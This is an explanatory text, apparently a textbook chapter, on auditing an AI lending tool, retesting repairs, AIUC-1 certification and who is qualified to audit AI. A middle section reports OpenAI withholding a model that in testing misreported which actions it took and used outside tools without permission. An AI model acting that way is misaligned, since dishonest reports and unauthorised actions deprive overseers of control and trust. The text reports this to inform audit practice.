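The bank's managers propose either hiring a seventh reviewer or changing the referral cut-off so that the tool sends only 4% of applications to staff. The table compares both options with the current arrangement and a team of eight, assuming cases arrive steadily.

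| Arrangement | Cases arriving per hour | Cases the team can check per hour | Left after eight hours | Left if one reviewer is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers, 5% referred | 100 | 90 | 80 | 200 |
| Seven reviewers, 5% referred | 100 | 105 | 0 | 80 |
| Six reviewers, 4% referred | 80 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| Eight reviewers, 5% referred | 100 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

A seventh reviewer leaves the team with 20 spare minutes an hour, or less than three minutes per reviewer. If one reviewer were absent, the backlog of 80 cases from the failed trial would return.

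Referring 4% of applications is cheaper and gives the team more slack, saving almost 11 hours of reviewing over an eight-hour peak day. However, the tool alone would decide 160 applications a day that a person would have checked under the old cut-off, twice as many as the software sent out unchecked in the trial. The bank would meet its criterion only because these applications would no longer count as "referred".

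The change could still be reasonable if the tool decides those 160 applications well, so the tool needs a new accuracy test. The earlier test used 10,000 past loans, and if those resemble new applications, only about 100 of them would fall between the old and new cut-offs. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 300 such cases without an error to rule out an error rate above 1%, and finding that many would take about 30,000 past loans. The auditor should also recalculate the approval rates for each sex and age band, since many of the affected applicants might belong to one group.

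Neither proposal repairs the queue software, and repairing only the software would not be enough. If six reviewers faced peak demand every day, the repaired software would hold the leftover cases, but the backlog would grow by 80 a day and reach 400 by the end of a week. The most reliable plan is to repair the queue and hire two reviewers. It costs the most in wages but lets the bank keep all its checks.

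### Who decides

The committee decides on release, and the auditor only reports. An auditor who approved the release would have a stake in defending it at the next audit. A project manager whose bonus depends on the launch date shouldn't decide either.

Someone must also accept the remaining risk, because no system is certain to pass every test. That person should control the business that would bear the harm and have the authority to stop the tool. The bank's head of risk might accept the revealing error messages for 30 days, but a risk of wrongful refusals should go to the committee or the board. The written acceptance should state the size of the risk, the reason for taking it and the date the acceptance expires. Until someone repairs the fault, the auditor should list the finding as "accepted", not "closed".

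Nobody at the bank can waive a legal requirement by accepting the risk, and a manager shouldn't use a risk acceptance to bypass the rule that a person checks every referred application. If the bank wants to check only a sample, it should rewrite the rule openly and let the auditor test the new rule.

### Retesting a repair

If the head of lending reports that the queue is fixed and shows the auditor a closed repair ticket, that is still only grade 2 evidence, so the auditor needs a new trial before closing the finding. HireVue's auditor skipped this step and relied on the company's assurances about its remedies.

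The retest should use the original criterion but new planted errors, because the reviewers may remember the old ones. It should also continue into the next morning. If the software releases the held decisions when the office opens, the repair has only moved the fault from the evening to the morning. The auditor then reruns some of the tests the tool passed before, in case the repair broke something else.

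Each retest raises the chance of a lucky pass. For reviewers who catch 85% of errors in the long run, the chance of meeting the target of 90 at least once rises from about 10% with one trial to about 27% with three. The report should therefore include every attempt, and the bank should have to change something before each retest.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to release the model in October, and its own researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

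Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the company's decision in an interview with the Journal for Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without human help, but it was worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization".

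In the terms used for the loan tool, OpenAI applied a gate rather than an average, which might have let the gains in ability make up for the losses in honesty. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month. This made the decision easier than many, because customers could keep using that model, just as the bank's customers can keep using the old process.

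The case is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercially important release, a step Zeff called rare for a major developer. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the tests, because OpenAI set the passing standard, ran the tests and made the decision. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month. A customer would want that model's results on the same tests to learn whether OpenAI had solved the two problems.

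### Why conclusions expire

Configuration changes, such as an edit to one line of the model's instructions, can make an audit's conclusions outdated, as can a change in who uses the tool.

Suppose the bank hires its two extra reviewers and passes the retest, and the marketing department then opens the tool to self-employed applicants, perhaps without knowing about the reviewers. Self-employed people make up 10% of applications, and the tool refers 15% of them because their incomes vary. At peak, the reviewers now receive 90 cases an hour from other applicants and 30 from the self-employed. The total of 120 is the most that eight people can check without breaks, so there is no spare capacity left.

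To catch such changes, the bank and the auditor should agree in advance on which events reopen which tests.

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | Tests to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, including a supplier's update | The model may decide old cases differently. | The regression set; if decisions change, also accuracy, group differences and hostile input |
| New instructions or referral cut-off | Different applications may reach the reviewers. | Accuracy on the affected cases and group differences; the human check if referrals rise |
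| New tool or permission | The system can take actions that nobody tested. | Permissions, hostile input and the shutdown drill |
| New group of users | The test cases may not resemble them. | Accuracy, group differences and the human check at the new referral rate |
| Traffic above the tested peak | Queues grow, and calls to the filter time out. | All load tests |
| Fewer or newer reviewers | The team may work more slowly or miss more errors. | The human check, with planted errors |
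| A serious incident or an unexplained rise in complaints | The original tests may have missed a fault. | The safeguard that failed, plus a search of the log for earlier cases |
| Twelve months without any of these | Applicants and the economy change gradually. | Accuracy on recent loans and the failure drills |

Someone outside the development team should decide whether a change triggers a full audit, because developers under pressure tend to see their own changes as minor. But if even spelling corrections required a full audit, staff would soon stop reporting changes. The regression set is a sensible filter because it takes few resources to run and shows which changes need a closer look.

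An unannounced change by a supplier can make a retest necessary. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, has listed unexpected changes by providers among the risks of AI in finance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, agreed with this list in a submission.

### AIUC-1, a certificate with regular retests

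AIUC launched AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, in 2025. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

Many of the certification's controls concern whether the agent resists hidden instructions, invents answers, leaks data or uses tools without permission. Others concern the company behind it, which needs an owner for the agent, a formal approval process, a plan for failures and checks on its suppliers. The company must also guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks and have people review outputs flagged as harmful.

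Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, describes a certification process that typically takes four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to certify. AIUC looks for gaps and helps the company close them, then tests the agents in production against hostile scenarios. Finally, an audit determines whether the agents meet the standard. Because the tests take place in production, the certificate can't replace a readiness audit of an unreleased agent.

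AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an accredited audit firm collects evidence and writes the report. The accounting and compliance firm Schellman (2026) became the first such auditor in February 2026. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November. Sensiba says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. The standards body BSI describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which sounds closer to a policy review. Buyers should therefore check what the auditor examined for a given certificate.

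The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide. These tests are much more frequent than most audits. But if a vendor changes its agent at a random time between quarterly tests, the new version runs for about six weeks on average before it is tested. A buyer could close this gap with a contract that requires a retest whenever the vendor changes the model or gives the agent a new tool.

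Each certificate covers particular agents. KPMG's covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff to record their expertise, CFO Dive reported. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certificate "evidence of rigor" that "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". Since June 2026, certified companies have also been able to show an AIUC-1 mark in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of cloud providers (2026). Someone who sees only the mark could easily assume it covers everything the company sells.

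### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2 reports, announced a joint certification. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), so a buyer would get assurance about both a supplier's general controls and its agent. The certification is being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

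Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two partners call their certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It is probably not comprehensive for a lender, because neither SOC 2's five subjects nor AIUC-1's six areas include fair lending by name. The bank would still have to ask for its own tests of approval rates.

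### Objections to AIUC's role

Zeltser questions how independent AIUC-1 certification is. Outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors can choose which product, tools and data to submit, and could certify their least risky agent while selling a riskier one.

Vendors also choose their auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. With SOC reports, for example, some accountants warn that the push for high-volume work may reduce quality and objectivity, the Journal of Accountancy reported under a headline about promises of "fast and easy" reports.

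Zeltser's greatest concern is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He credits Zack Korman with arguing that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it to companies paying the agencies that rate their credit, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps close gaps, which adds to the problem because its testers may have to fail an agent that their colleagues helped repair.

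AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would bear losses when certified agents fail. This is a serious argument because most auditors have no comparable stake in being right. But the incentive applies only to agents that AIUC insures and to harm that leads to a claim. If an agent wrongly turned away customers who never found out why, few of them would complain and AIUC might lose nothing. The joint offering could answer the objection about accreditation if the AICPA, or another body independent of AIUC, took over approving the auditors.

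Zeltser still considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also suggests looking closely at the tests behind the safety and society controls, because a vendor can meet some of those requirements with documents alone.

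## Whether auditors must have built AI systems themselves

When the bank next puts an audit out to tender, it may have to choose between a firm of engineers who have built lending software and a firm of accountants who have audited banks for 20 years. The engineers will argue that nobody can judge a system they couldn't have built, while the accountants will say that checking is a separate skill that engineers rarely learn.

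The bank probably needs expertise in both how software fails and how evidence can mislead, because different parts of an audit depend on each. Neither of the two main sets of qualification rules requires an auditor to have built anything, and there is little evidence on whether builders find more faults. Many people who argue publicly about this also sell training, certificates or audits, so it helps to know what each stands to gain.

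### The case for builders

Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, told a conference of accountants in May 2025 that someone who assures an AI system should at least have used such systems, but should also have been "involved with building systems". *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), a report by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, covers his remarks.

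Builders know where systems tend to break. A programmer who has written queue software knows that it needs a rule for work left over when the program stops, and would probably have asked the bank about that rule on the first morning. The bank's auditor discovered it only at the end of a full-day trial. If a credit model predicts defaults almost perfectly, someone who has trained one will check whether its inputs include data from after the loan decision.

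Builders are also harder to fool with staged evidence. A company can demonstrate its tool on cases it has rehearsed, report the best of ten runs, or test a copy that is faster than the real system. An engineer may recognise these shortcuts because they have been tempted to take them too.

In *The Auditor*, an anonymous blogger at thesythesis.ai claims that in AI "the competence to verify is the competence to produce". An accountant can examine a bank's balance sheet without knowing how to run a bank, because accounting methods apply across businesses. The blogger argues that AI has no such method, so an auditor judging whether a frontier model's safeguards are adequate must understand how the developer chose the training data and how that type of model fails. As a warning, the blogger cites the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to mortgage securities before 2008 without the tools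 to analyse them.

The argument shows that auditors must understand what they examine, but not that they must have built it. An analyst can understand a mortgage security without having put one together. The issuers also paid the rating agencies, which could explain the bad ratings just as well. The blogger's other example counts against requiring that experience, since drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration are pharmacologists and statisticians who could work for drug companies but chose government careers.

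James's standard is also less demanding than it sounds. EY runs a scheme called Client Zero, in which it tries out AI on its internal systems before offering it to clients. James said the scheme gives staff who are not AI developers some experience of what goes into assembling a system. An accountant could gain that experience without becoming an engineer. EY would benefit if clients came to expect it, since few small audit firms can afford a similar scheme.

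### The case for professional auditors

An auditor learns to choose a sample the client can't predict, trace a record to its source, follow up the one entry that doesn't fit, and document the work so that a stranger can repeat it. Building software teaches some of this, but not the habit of doubting a cooperative client. If the bank said that 80 sign-offs were missing because the log had been slow, an engineer who had seen slow logs might accept the explanation, while an auditor would ask when the 80 letters went out.

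Some builders make the same point about their colleagues. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, worried that some people in AI ethics are "technically quite competent" but naive, and could be fooled by a company that wanted a narrow audit. She said this in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 research paper with the same title as DeepLearning.AI's article. O'Neil sells audits, so she has a reason to stress the difference between good and bad auditors.

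Many useful tests require no knowledge of AI. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its law on hiring algorithms. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about these algorithms. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The test required only a telephone and the idea of checking whether the complaints process worked instead of reading its description. Finding the shortage of reviewers at the bank took only simple arithmetic.

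People have also found faults in systems they had no part in building. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites an analysis by ProPublica journalists, who examined a score that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The journalists found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. A rule that auditors must have built AI systems themselves could exclude people like these journalists.

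The claim that professional auditors are more independent is weaker. Their profession has rules on independence, but *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on lessons from other kinds of auditing, points to a clear precedent for auditors being compromised when the companies they audit select, pay or employ them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare types of auditor and expect those selected by the audited company to be lenient. This applies to accountants as much as to engineers. If the bank wants independence, it should consider who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can end the contract before it considers anyone's training.

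### The case for mixed teams

At the same conference, Cari Miller called AI assurance a "team sport" and divided it into three areas. Oversight covers an organisation's policies and how it carries them out, performance covers the system's accuracy and robustness, and design covers how data moves through the system and where the gaps are. Miller would want a data scientist for performance, but suggests that an industrial-organisational psychologist, who studies how people behave at work, might suit the governance side. At the bank, such a psychologist might explain better than a programmer why the six reviewers caught fewer errors in the afternoon.

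Miller adds that what the system is used for also matters, since assessing a self-driving car is very different from assessing a hiring tool. James agrees with her that the field will need data scientists, statisticians, lawyers, ethicists and experts on particular sectors, so they disagree mostly about how much each team member should know about the others' work.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, also wants both kinds of expertise. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to evaluate governance, controls and evidence. She argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of a system.

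Both speakers have an interest in this answer. Miller heads AI governance and research at the Center for Inclusive Change, which she founded, so she could serve on an audit team that includes governance specialists. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, including audits for AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents. A rule that only builders could audit would threaten its business, while a rule requiring accredited teams would help it. The speakers may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no financial interest in the answer.

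Financial auditors have used outside specialists for decades. If a company's accounts depend on the size of an oil field or the cost of future pensions, the auditor brings in a petroleum engineer or an actuary. Under the PCAOB's standards, the auditor must assess the specialist's skill and objectivity, define the specialist's work, and judge whether the result supports the figure in the accounts. The auditor doesn't need to know how to do the specialist's calculation, but remains responsible for the audit opinion.

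Brundage and colleagues propose much the same for frontier AI. If one organisation doesn't have all the necessary skills, a lead auditor should bring in subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. They would let large professional firms work with specialist testing organisations through subcontracts or as a consortium.

An accountant who leads the bank's audit can ask an engineer which version of the code they read, what they skipped and what would have changed their mind, but may not notice if the answers are poor. This weakness is tolerable when the specialist handles one part of the audit, as the petroleum engineer does. In an audit of a frontier model, most of the evidence is technical and an accountant in charge would have to trust the specialists on nearly everything, so an experienced engineer with training in auditing would be a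 better leader.

### What two current rules require

ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security professionals, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold an audit or accounting qualification. ISACA first accepted the main certificate for internal auditors, the US qualification for public accountants and its own certificate for information systems auditors. In 2025 it added six accounting credentials from Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan.

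None of the nine qualifications is in building AI. An accountant who has never trained a model can therefore apply, but an experienced AI engineer must first qualify as an auditor. The certificate covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. ISACA says it designed the certificate for experienced auditors, so the bank shouldn't treat it as proof that somebody can read code. ISACA also benefits from the rule, because its own auditor certificate makes holders eligible to apply.

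ISO/IEC 42006 is more balanced. It applies to the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. India's accreditation board reproduces its clauses in a checklist for those bodies, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. Each auditor needs:

- professional education or training equivalent to a university education
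- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more "related to AI systems"
- at least 24 hours of training that covers auditing
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years.

The standard's closest equivalent to a rule that auditors must have built AI systems is the required year of experience "related to AI systems". That wording seems to cover buying models or writing policies about them, as well as training them. A data protection officer with some audit experience and a year of work on AI policy could therefore qualify. An engineer with ten years in credit modelling but no audits would first need audit experience, which would take only weeks to acquire.

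The standard requires every auditor to be able to apply knowledge of AI, but the team can share expertise in the technical side of whatever it is auditing. Between them, the team's members must understand software development and techniques such as machine learning.

Certification bodies may bring in outside technical experts under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard that ISO/IEC 42006 supplements. These experts must sign an agreement on confidentiality and impartiality and disclose any past or present relationship with the company being audited. According to NABCB, ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't let certification bodies outsource audits to another organisation, but contracting an individual expert doesn't count as outsourcing.

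These requirements are suited to auditing a management system. Meeting them is weak evidence that someone can run a load test, so a bank hiring a qualified ISO/IEC 42001 auditor for a readiness audit should still ask what systems that person has tested.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, calls on AI developers to hire outside auditors to assess their safeguards, and six companies have promised to do so. According to Desai, the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

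*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted.

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
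| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies may also hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors would check. A developer might then ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would be checking its own work. Desai warns of a similar problem when a firm evaluates controls it helped design.

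### The UK's plan for a profession

The British government has started with auditors' qualifications, but progress is slow. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that firms struggled to hire people with the right mix of skills and relied on training auditors in-house. Certificates existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any.

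The government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms. It chose to begin with the first because it thought the market too immature for the other two. It worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, to study what AI auditors need to know. The study found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and the relevant industry. Governance roles rely more on skills such as leadership, while technical roles need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. This supports Miller's view that the necessary skills depend on the task, though needing to understand a system deeply is different from needing to have built one.

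In June 2026, the government announced a consortium to lay the groundwork for the profession, led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. Its members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. None of the members is primarily an AI developer, though the trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group.

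The consortium aims to produce a skills framework in its first year, along with a voluntary code of ethics and guidance on what information auditors need. If that year began with the announcement, the framework could arrive as late as June 2027, months after the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors. The consortium has not yet decided whether the profession should use certificates or a register. BCS has called for a register of AI assurance professionals. BCS is a membership body, so it could gain members from one.

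### Which tasks need a builder

The bank can more easily settle whether auditors must have built AI systems if it considers one task at a time. The table shows a reasonable division of the work for the loan tool, though another auditor might divide some of it differently.

| Task | Most useful experience | What others might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which failures to provoke | Building similar software | What happens to unfinished work when a program stops |
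| Reading the code and settings | Building similar software | A time limit that sends out decisions nobody has checked |
| Checking the model's accuracy | Training credit models | A data field that was filled in only after the loan |
| Tracing records to their source | Auditing | A sample that the bank was able to predict or steer |
| Running the trial with the reviewers | Auditing or psychology | Staff who work differently because someone is watching |
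| Judging gaps in approval rates | Statistics and lending law | A gap due to chance, or a lawful reason for a real one |
| Deciding what the evidence supports | Auditing | A claim that goes further than the test behind it |

Experience building AI systems matters most at the start, when somebody has to imagine how the system could fail. Once the team has decided to run the tool past closing time, a careful person with no programming experience can count the unchecked decisions. The bank could therefore hire an engineer for a few days to help design the tests and read the code, and leave most of the rest to others.

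The experience also has to be relevant. Someone who has built chatbots for ten years may know less about credit scoring than a bank auditor who has reviewed five credit models. James said only that an assurer should have been involved with building systems, so the bank has to decide which systems count.

### Whether the experience must be recent

Programmers dealt with overfull queues and failed connections long before language models existed, so an engineer who stopped writing code ten years ago could still have found the bank's closing-time fault. But that engineer might not know that a language model can obey an instruction hidden in an applicant's uploaded document. An auditor of an AI agent therefore needs more recent experience than an auditor of a simple scoring formula.

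ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to have audit experience from the past five years, but their required year of AI-related experience can be older. They must also keep their knowledge of AI up to date, and training or regular audits can count towards this. For the bank, recent audits of similar systems may substitute well for recent building, because an auditor who examines ten lending tools a year sees more faults than an engineer who maintains one.

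### Independence in a small field

The people with the most recent experience building frontier AI often have the closest ties to the companies that develop it. A former employee may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues, or may have helped to build the system under audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods before former employees audit a developer and before auditors join a developer they have audited.

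A long wait before engineers can audit a former employer could exclude the people whose knowledge the audit needs. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises a two-year gap between consulting for a client and taking part in its certification as a safeguard. If a similar gap applied to a developer's former engineers, and their knowledge stayed current for three years after they left, each would have one year to audit that developer with current knowledge. If it stayed current for only 18 months, the developer could never get a lead auditor with up-to-date experience of its systems.

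Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. The auditor would have to justify and disclose the exception. A former insider might still control the work while the lead auditor was in charge only in name. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and note that making lead auditors sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. Signing makes the lead auditor answerable for the report, but it won't help one who can't tell when technical advice is slanted.

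Owning shares can also create a conflict of interest, and many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client. In other industries, people often become concerned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only the Accord's six signatories, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

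The paper proposes enlarging the pool of auditors by training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills, and by accrediting auditors at several levels, with extra endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited tasks, such as technical analysis. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from greater demand for audits, though some of the proposed rules would restrict whom those organisations could hire.

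Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and for cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They recommend that public bodies become directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could handle governance audits and tests that don't require this access, under public oversight. Public staff don't depend on a developer for their next contract, but they could still leave to work for one, so they would need cooling-off periods too. The study compares how the regimes work but doesn't measure which catch the most faults.

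The bank can find an independent engineer much more easily, because banks, software suppliers and universities employ many people who have built credit models. It can therefore insist on someone who has never worked for it or its vendors. It should be more careful about hiring a firm that both builds and audits lending tools, since that firm might hope to sell the bank a replacement for the tool it criticises. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certification prevent part of this conflict by prohibiting certification bodies from advising their clients on managing AI.

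### What auditors said in a survey

*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people working in or near algorithm auditing, only 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Most thought a good audit needs technical reviews of a system's inputs and outputs, and qualitative risk assessments from both inside and outside the company. Each of these four elements had the support of between 77% and 80% of respondents. These opinions show broad support for mixed skills, but the paper's main results don't compare the work of auditors who had built systems with the work of those who hadn't.

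One survey result may seem to weaken the case for requiring auditors to have built AI systems, but it could easily be due to chance. When the survey proposed that audits for bias could ignore a system's code and methods and look only at unequal outcomes, 74% of respondents disagreed, compared with only 33% of those who audited their own employers' systems and 38% of those who audited companies with which they had no contract. Perhaps practitioners had learned that the code reveals less than outsiders imagine. But one group had only 12 people and the other 11, so each of the two lower percentages represents about four people.

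The survey also suggests that factors other than skill hold audits back. Of the outside auditors hired by companies, 58% lacked necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, a problem that no in-house auditor reported. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. An experienced engineer can't read code that the bank withholds, or protect applicants from faults that the bank doesn't fix.

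When respondents ranked 13 possible regulations, 75 of them put the accreditation of auditors last. The paper still recommends considering accreditation, but warns that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude independent researchers, journalists and community groups. A requirement to have built AI systems would exclude many of the same people.

### One law, two reviews

The New York audit allows a rare comparison of two reviews of the same companies. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring algorithms to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

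DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller found 17 potential violations, as do Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper advises employers on the law, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the consultancy that HireVue hired to audit its algorithms, so both firms could gain business from stricter enforcement. According to Timko and Schmidt, the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results.

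The Comptroller explains the gap in terms of procedure. The city agency had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither. This suggests that reviewers of any background can miss a great deal by skipping steps, though technical advice might also have helped. Neither account describes the reviewers' technical backgrounds, so the gap doesn't show whether people who have built AI systems make better or worse auditors.

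The 17 are only potential violations, and several may concern the same company. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all of them fully, though it agreed to consult the technology office in future. Even if half of the 17 were false alarms, the agency would have missed most of the rest.

The reviewers were also reading published summaries, which is closer to a policy review than to a readiness audit. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 bias audits under the law, and noted that even some of the auditors say these audits are not complete evaluations of a hiring tool. A reviewer who checks summaries well may still be poor at finding faults in the tool itself.

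### Comparing teams on planted defects

A better test would give several teams the same system with planted defects and count how many each team finds. Brundage and colleagues suggest two related checks on audit quality, which are having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Both checks measure only whether auditors agree, whereas organisers who know the planted defects can also check whether the auditors' findings are correct.

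For example, the organisers could put 20 defects into a copy of the loan tool. Five could be in the code, five in the data and five in the way staff work. The last five could be pieces of staged evidence, such as a report of a test that never took place. Some teams would have only engineers, some only auditors, and some both. Every team would have the same number of people, the same access and 75 hours of work, because otherwise a mixed team might win just by being larger.

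Engineers and auditors should choose the defects together, because engineers choosing alone would probably pick the kinds of fault that engineers notice. The organisers should also count false alarms, because a team that reports 200 problems will find most of the 20 real ones by accident. Reporting results for each kind of defect, rather than only naming an overall winner, would show which tasks need building experience.

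One team of each kind wouldn't be enough, because teams differ for reasons other than their backgrounds. Suppose teams of engineers find 14 defects on average and teams of auditors find ten, with a standard deviation of about four among teams of the same kind. With five teams of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about two fewer defects for the engineers to ten more, so the experiment wouldn't show which group was better. With ten teams of each kind, it would run from about 0.2 to 7.8 more, which narrowly favours the engineers.

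Ten teams of each of the three kinds would need 2,250 hours in total. At $200 an hour, that would cost $450,000, about as much as one AAL-1 audit of a frontier developer. A government or an insurer could afford this more easily than a single bank.

Even if the engineers clearly did better, that wouldn't prove that building AI systems had made them better auditors, since people who become engineers may differ from other auditors in other ways. To test James's claim directly, the organisers could take 40 auditors and randomly assign half to help build AI systems and half to further audit training, both for three months. If those who had helped build systems then found more planted defects, that experience would be the likely reason.

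The bank can test bidders before it hires one, because it already has a system with a serious known fault. It could pay each bidder for two days' work on a copy of version 1.0 without mentioning the unchecked decisions. The bank can't rank bidders on a single fault, since a good team may miss it and a weak one may find it by luck. But it would see whether each bidder asked to run the tool past closing time or only asked for the written rule.
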